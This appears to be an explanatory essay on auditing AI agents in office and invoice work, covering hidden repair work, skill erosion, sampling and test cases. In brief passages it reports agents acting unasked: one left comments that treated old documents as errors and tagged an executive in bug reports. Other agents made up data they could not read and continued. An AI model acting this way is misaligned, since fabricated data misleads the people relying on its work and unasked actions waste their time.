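In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an agent that Google, their employer, had placed in more than 20 of its teams. It could read a team's chats and shared files, report software bugs, schedule meetings and comment on documents, often without being asked. Over five months it produced more than 11,000 responses.

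In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and the others were program managers, research scientists and a product manager. Four had used the agent for five months and four for only a week. The researchers deliberately chose people with favorable and unfavorable opinions, so the interviews show what kinds of trouble arose but not how often. Some co-authors had built the agent, but they took no part in the interviews or the analysis.

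Much of the trouble came from norms that nobody had stated. People on a team know that an old version of a document is a record of what they once thought, but Team Agent treated every file as current. In one team, it compared documents and left comments wherever the documents differed, as if the differences were mistakes. The developers arrived the next day to many alerts and interrupted their normal work to review them. One participant said the agent "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". In another team, it tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports that were for the engineers to handle. A third participant felt obliged to watch everything it did.

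The study did not measure how many hours people lost this way. The agent's log would not show the lost time, since it would list each comment as a completed action. An auditor would have to ask the developers or count the comments they dismissed.

The same agent also uncovered a bug in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried, and it found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month. A team that values such finds may put up with a lot of tidying and never report it.

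A larger survey gives some idea of how much repair goes unreported. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory questioned 1,150 full-time desk workers in the US. Of these, 40% had received poor work that a colleague had made with AI in the previous month, and they estimated that each incident took about two hours to sort out. Fortune (2025) reports that only about a third tell their teammates when this happens. The survey covered work from colleagues, whom people may not want to embarrass. People might complain more freely about an agent if they know whom to tell.

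*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes a study by Fox and colleagues (2023) of two waste-handling workplaces, where workers used their knowledge of the site to keep adjusting and repairing the AI technology. Fox and colleagues use "patchwork" to mean the effort that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. Patchwork is a problem for an auditor because it makes the system look more reliable than it is. If the month-end accountant corrects every wrongly charged bill, the budget reports will be accurate and the agent will get credit for the accountant's work.

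### When nobody is left to notice

Somebody has to notice that something is wrong before it can be repaired. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that lost this ability to notice problems over seven years without realizing it. The firm, in Northern Europe, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies. The researchers were studying automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with a task that software used to do. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm, between 2016 and 2020.

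The task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. An accountant spreads the cost of each asset over several years, which is called depreciation. In the firm's country, the amount for a given year can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return, and somebody has to track the difference. From 2008, a specialized program did this and filled in the tax forms. It followed fixed rules and was almost never wrong. The accountants stopped examining its reports, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax agency sent a question, one accountant pasted in the answer the program suggested.

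In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They found that they no longer knew how to do the work.

After the change, nobody recorded the differences between the two sets of depreciation, because the accountants had not known that the old program was doing it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, adds that the accountants could not say everything the new system needed to do, and that the firm had left this step out as a "luxury feature". The firm discovered the mistake when clients and the tax agency asked why balance sheets didn't match. This happened some months after the change according to the 2023 paper, though an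 accountant quoted in the earlier paper remembered it as a year. The firm had to hire the old program's supplier to work out the correct figures.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with four feedback loops:

| Loop | How it works | What happened at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | The work is hard, so people do it attentively, gain skill and find it easier | Accountants who judged cases by hand became faster at judging new ones |
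| Reliance | The work is hard, so people hand it to software and find it easier at once | The program calculated depreciation and filled in the forms |
| Individual skill erosion | People who rely on software become complacent, pay less attention and lose skill, which makes the work harder for them and increases their reliance | Accountants rarely opened the function that explained the program's calculations |
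| Organizational skill erosion | Software improves results, so managers stop enforcing training, and staff pay less attention and lose skill | One employee was responsible for keeping up with the rules, and training was optional for the others |

The first two loops are two ways of making the work easier, and a firm can use both. The other two reinforce themselves, and nobody sees their effect while the software is running. Good software makes this worse. The accountants trusted the program because neither the tax agency nor the auditors complained about its reports. An agent that makes obvious mistakes might keep people more alert than this program did, but one that makes rare and plausible mistakes probably would not.

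One of the accountants had never handled fixed assets before the program arrived, so she had no knowledge of the work to lose. An invoice office would have the same problem with everyone it hired after the agent took over.

The firm recovered. The accountants studied tax rules, worked out the old program's logic from its stored records, and wrote manuals. Managers made training compulsory, and by mid-2017 skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. In the 2018 paper, he pointed out that profit margins in outsourced accounting are too thin for so much manual work, though he also said he could never undervalue know-how.

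His view is reasonable. The program did the task well for seven years, and the harm came when the firm removed it without knowing everything it did. But the researchers studied only one firm, and they relied on what people remembered about their skills and did not test those skills.

Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024) give some reason to think other companies lose knowledge in the same way. For *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, they interviewed professionals at various companies about software robots in accounting and identified five problems. One, as the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* explains, is that employees who depend on robots may forget how to do the task themselves. The other four concern how companies adopt and manage robots. Companies use them as a quick fix for a faulty system and leave the fault in place. Robots are easy to set up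 without oversight, which creates security risks and weakens controls. They cost more than companies expect once maintenance is included. They are also complicated to govern, because a company has to balance central control against departments' freedom to try things out.

The interviews do not show how common each problem is, but the first and last could easily combine. If a robot corrects a known error in the purchasing system every night, and the people who know about the error leave, nobody will understand why payments go wrong when somebody switches the robot off.

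Mirispelakotuwa's doctoral project, *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss*, has found that parts of a company's process knowledge survive automation. Mirispelakotuwa distinguishes knowledge of the order of steps, knowledge of the circumstances that affect them, and hands-on experience. The order of steps should be the easiest to recover, because the written procedure and the log both contain it. They contain much less of the experience that would make somebody suspicious of an ordinary-looking bill.

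Even people who keep their skills may stop speaking up. One of Qadri and colleagues' participants described a "bystander effect" in team chats. When somebody asked for help and the agent replied, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing, even though the reply had not helped. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that when AI took on a managing role, workers felt that its output was presumed correct. The AI also displaced conversations in which people had learned from one another and corrected mistakes. In the invoice office example, warehouse staff might still know about the broken delivery but no longer have anyone to tell.

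### Following an invoice and redoing it

To find these failures, an auditor can start with the people who use the agent's work. An ordinary walkthrough follows a transaction as far as the company's books, but for invoice 1057 the auditor would also talk to the accountant who prepares the budget reports, the buyer who deals with the supplier and, if possible, the supplier's own accounts department.

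The auditor should ask each person to open the last few items they received from the agent and show what they changed before using them. The auditor can then compare the agent's entry with the final version in the ledger. This will probably reveal more than asking whether the agent makes mistakes, because people who fix small things all day may not think of them as mistakes, just as nurses did not always recognize their workarounds. The auditor should also ask what each person used to hear from the clerk, or tell the clerk, and no longer does. This question is the most likely to bring up the broken delivery, because there is no correction to look at.

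Next, an expert should redo a sample of cases without seeing the agent's answer. Ana Ruiz would get the invoice, the emails and the supplier file as they stood on the day, and decide what to do. If she saw that the agent had paid, she might look for reasons to agree. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research in several fields showing that people tend to favor a system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

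The auditor should watch how she works as well as what she decides. She may reach the same decision as the agent, but only after reading a delivery note that the agent never opened. Any action she takes that is missing from the agent's trace could be a step the agent should have taken. Some of these actions will be habits that don't affect her decision, so the auditor should ask what she would have done if the delivery note had said something else.

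This test catches a missing step only if the expert redoing the case knows the step belongs there. At the accounting firm, an accountant who redid a case in 2014 would probably have left out the same step that everybody later missed, because nobody there knew about it. An office therefore has to begin while somebody still does the work well, and repeat the exercise often enough to keep that person in practice. Redoing 60 invoices a year at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours.

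### Choosing which invoices to redo

Suppose the office paid 10,000 invoices last year. Fifty of them needed the clerk's call, because each was the first bill from a supplier since it changed banks. They were among 1,000 invoices from suppliers whose bank details changed during the year. The other 950 were later bills, paid to accounts that somebody should already have confirmed. Ruiz has time to redo 60 invoices.

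| Where the 60 come from | Average number that needed the call | Chance that none of them did |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 invoices | 0.3 | about 74% |
| The 1,000 with changed bank details | 3 | just under 5% |

The two samples take the same amount of work, but the random one will usually miss the problem and the targeted one will almost always include it. The difference comes from knowing that changed bank details matter, which the clerk knew and the procedure left out.

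An auditor might choose this group anyway, because the fraud is well known. But some knowledge is specific to one office, such as a clerk's knowledge that a certain haulage firm charges twice for fuel every December, which no auditor would guess. An auditor who suspected only that some unusual kind of invoice mattered could divide the 10,000 into ten kinds of equal size and take six from each. If the invoices with changed bank details were one of the ten kinds, the chance of missing all 50 would still be about 73%, hardly better than with the random sample. Somebody who knew exactly when the clerk phoned could pick out the 50 and have Ruiz redo them all.

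So the conversations with downstream staff should come first, and what they reveal should guide the sample. A few random invoices are still worth including, because only they could expose something nobody thought to mention. But if Ruiz redid 30 invoices with changed bank details and 30 random ones, the chance of missing all 50 would rise to about 18%.

### Test cases and late results

Past invoices cover only situations that have already come up. The auditor can also invent invoices that require unwritten knowledge to handle correctly, and give them to the agent in a test copy of the system. These invoices test the agent, unlike the made-up runs in the weekly review, which test whether the reviewers are paying attention.

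Ruiz or a retired colleague should write the test cases, because the team that wrote the procedure would tend to produce cases that it covers. One case could be the haulage firm's December bill, and another could be an email from a familiar supplier with new bank details and a phone number that doesn't match the contract. Before the test, the author should write down which responses are acceptable, such as holding the payment or asking a named person. Each case also needs an ordinary counterpart, such as the haulage firm's June bill, because an agent that sends both to a person is only being cautious and hasn't recognized the problem.

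Each of these cases is useful only until the office writes a rule that covers it. Once the office has a written rule for the December fuel charge, the invoice tests only whether the agent follows that rule, and the author has to come up with a new case.

Some errors take longer to appear than any test lasts. The missing depreciation step went unnoticed for at least months, until people outside the firm asked about it. To catch such errors, an auditor can choose a group of invoices, say every tenth one paid in March, and look them up again in June, September and the following March. The evidence will be in other departments' records: suppliers' complaints, credit notes, reversed ledger entries and questions from the tax agency. Choosing the group in advance prevents anyone from quietly dropping the awkward cases.

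The office also needs to compare the agent's results with the clerk's. If accountants moved 3% of the agent's March bills to a different budget, but used to move 4% of the clerk's, the agent did no worse than the clerk on this measure. It is best to collect the clerk's figures before the agent starts. The office must also keep the traces of the chosen invoices until the last of these checks is done.

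### Reading escalations and corrections

The last procedure uses the questions the agent sends to people and the changes people make to its work, which the office may already have. *What Do You See in Your Bot?* (Oshri and Plugge, 2021) shows what an organization can learn from such evidence. It draws on interviews with 15 people at KAS Bank, a Dutch bank where five software robots handled 20 financial processes. When a robot couldn't complete a transaction, usually because data was missing or wrong, it put the case on a list of exceptions for staff to repair. In a trial, 20% of transactions went on the list. The bank wanted a robot to handle 2,000 transactions a week, so at that rate staff would have had 400 a week to repair.

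Every two months, bank employees called process champions reviewed the tasks the robots had failed to complete and looked for the causes. Developers used the findings to reduce failures. An invoice office could similarly sort its agent's questions by which fact was missing. If the agent has asked 30 times whether a supplier's new name after a merger is genuine, the office needs a rule about mergers, and an auditor can find that gap in the procedure without interviewing anybody.

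Corrections are harder to collect because people make them in many places. *Atria Dawn* (2026) suggests where to look. Its participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks they had done with agents, and a person had to help in 76% of the tasks. People usually helped by telling the agent something, and seldom took over the work. In a similar set of 627 tasks, 354 of the agents' main outputs needed substantial revision. The agent made the changes after feedback in 75% of those cases, and a person edited the output directly in 19%. Feedback normally stays in the agent's trace, where an auditor can read it. A direct edit will be in the history of the document or ledger, if those systems keep one. Participants reported all this from memory, so they probably left out many small repairs.

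Shared software can make such edits hard to trace. Qadri and colleagues note that when Team Agent set off a chain of changes in a shared document, people had no easy way to isolate, audit or undo them. The invoice agent should therefore have its own login in every system it uses, so that an auditor can list its entries and see which ones somebody later altered. The list would be more useful if people correcting an entry picked a reason from a short menu, such as "wrong budget" or "paid twice". If the office demanded a full report for each correction, people would probably go back to fixing errors quietly.

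Defenders of agents can go further and argue that agents bring unwritten work to light. On this view, a clerk who meets a gap in the rules deals with it without anyone else finding out, whereas an agent has to ask, and its question is recorded. KAS Bank's attempt to automate its work with robots offers some support. The attempt showed that staff knew their own steps well but little of the rest, so the developers struggled to describe the process from end to end, although they also had difficulty setting up robots for the whole process and eventually had them handle a mixture of transactions. The team that built agents for tourism firms likewise discovered unspoken assumptions when staff saw early versions.

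But an agent may carry on when data is missing, where a robot would stop. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), agents that struggled to read bills supplied as images made up the data and continued, although people found the task trivial. Newer models can probably read the bills, but they may still carry on when information is missing. In a 2026 test of office tasks, models often picked one of two matching emails without asking which one the user meant. Team Agent did much the same when it declared old documents wrong instead of asking which version was current.

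An agent can ask only about gaps it notices. It can notice a missing order number because the field is empty, but a missing check, such as a phone call, leaves no sign. Its questions are therefore more likely to reveal missing facts than missing checks. An auditor can treat each question as good evidence of a gap, but can't conclude from a shortage of questions that the procedure is complete.

Someone also has to be able to answer the questions. At KAS Bank, the employees who repaired exceptions could see little of the original data, and some found the work so discouraging that they looked for other jobs. If Ruiz left the invoice office, the agent might still ask whether a supplier had confirmed its new account, but a successor who had never made the call could find the fraudster's account number in the supplier file and answer yes.
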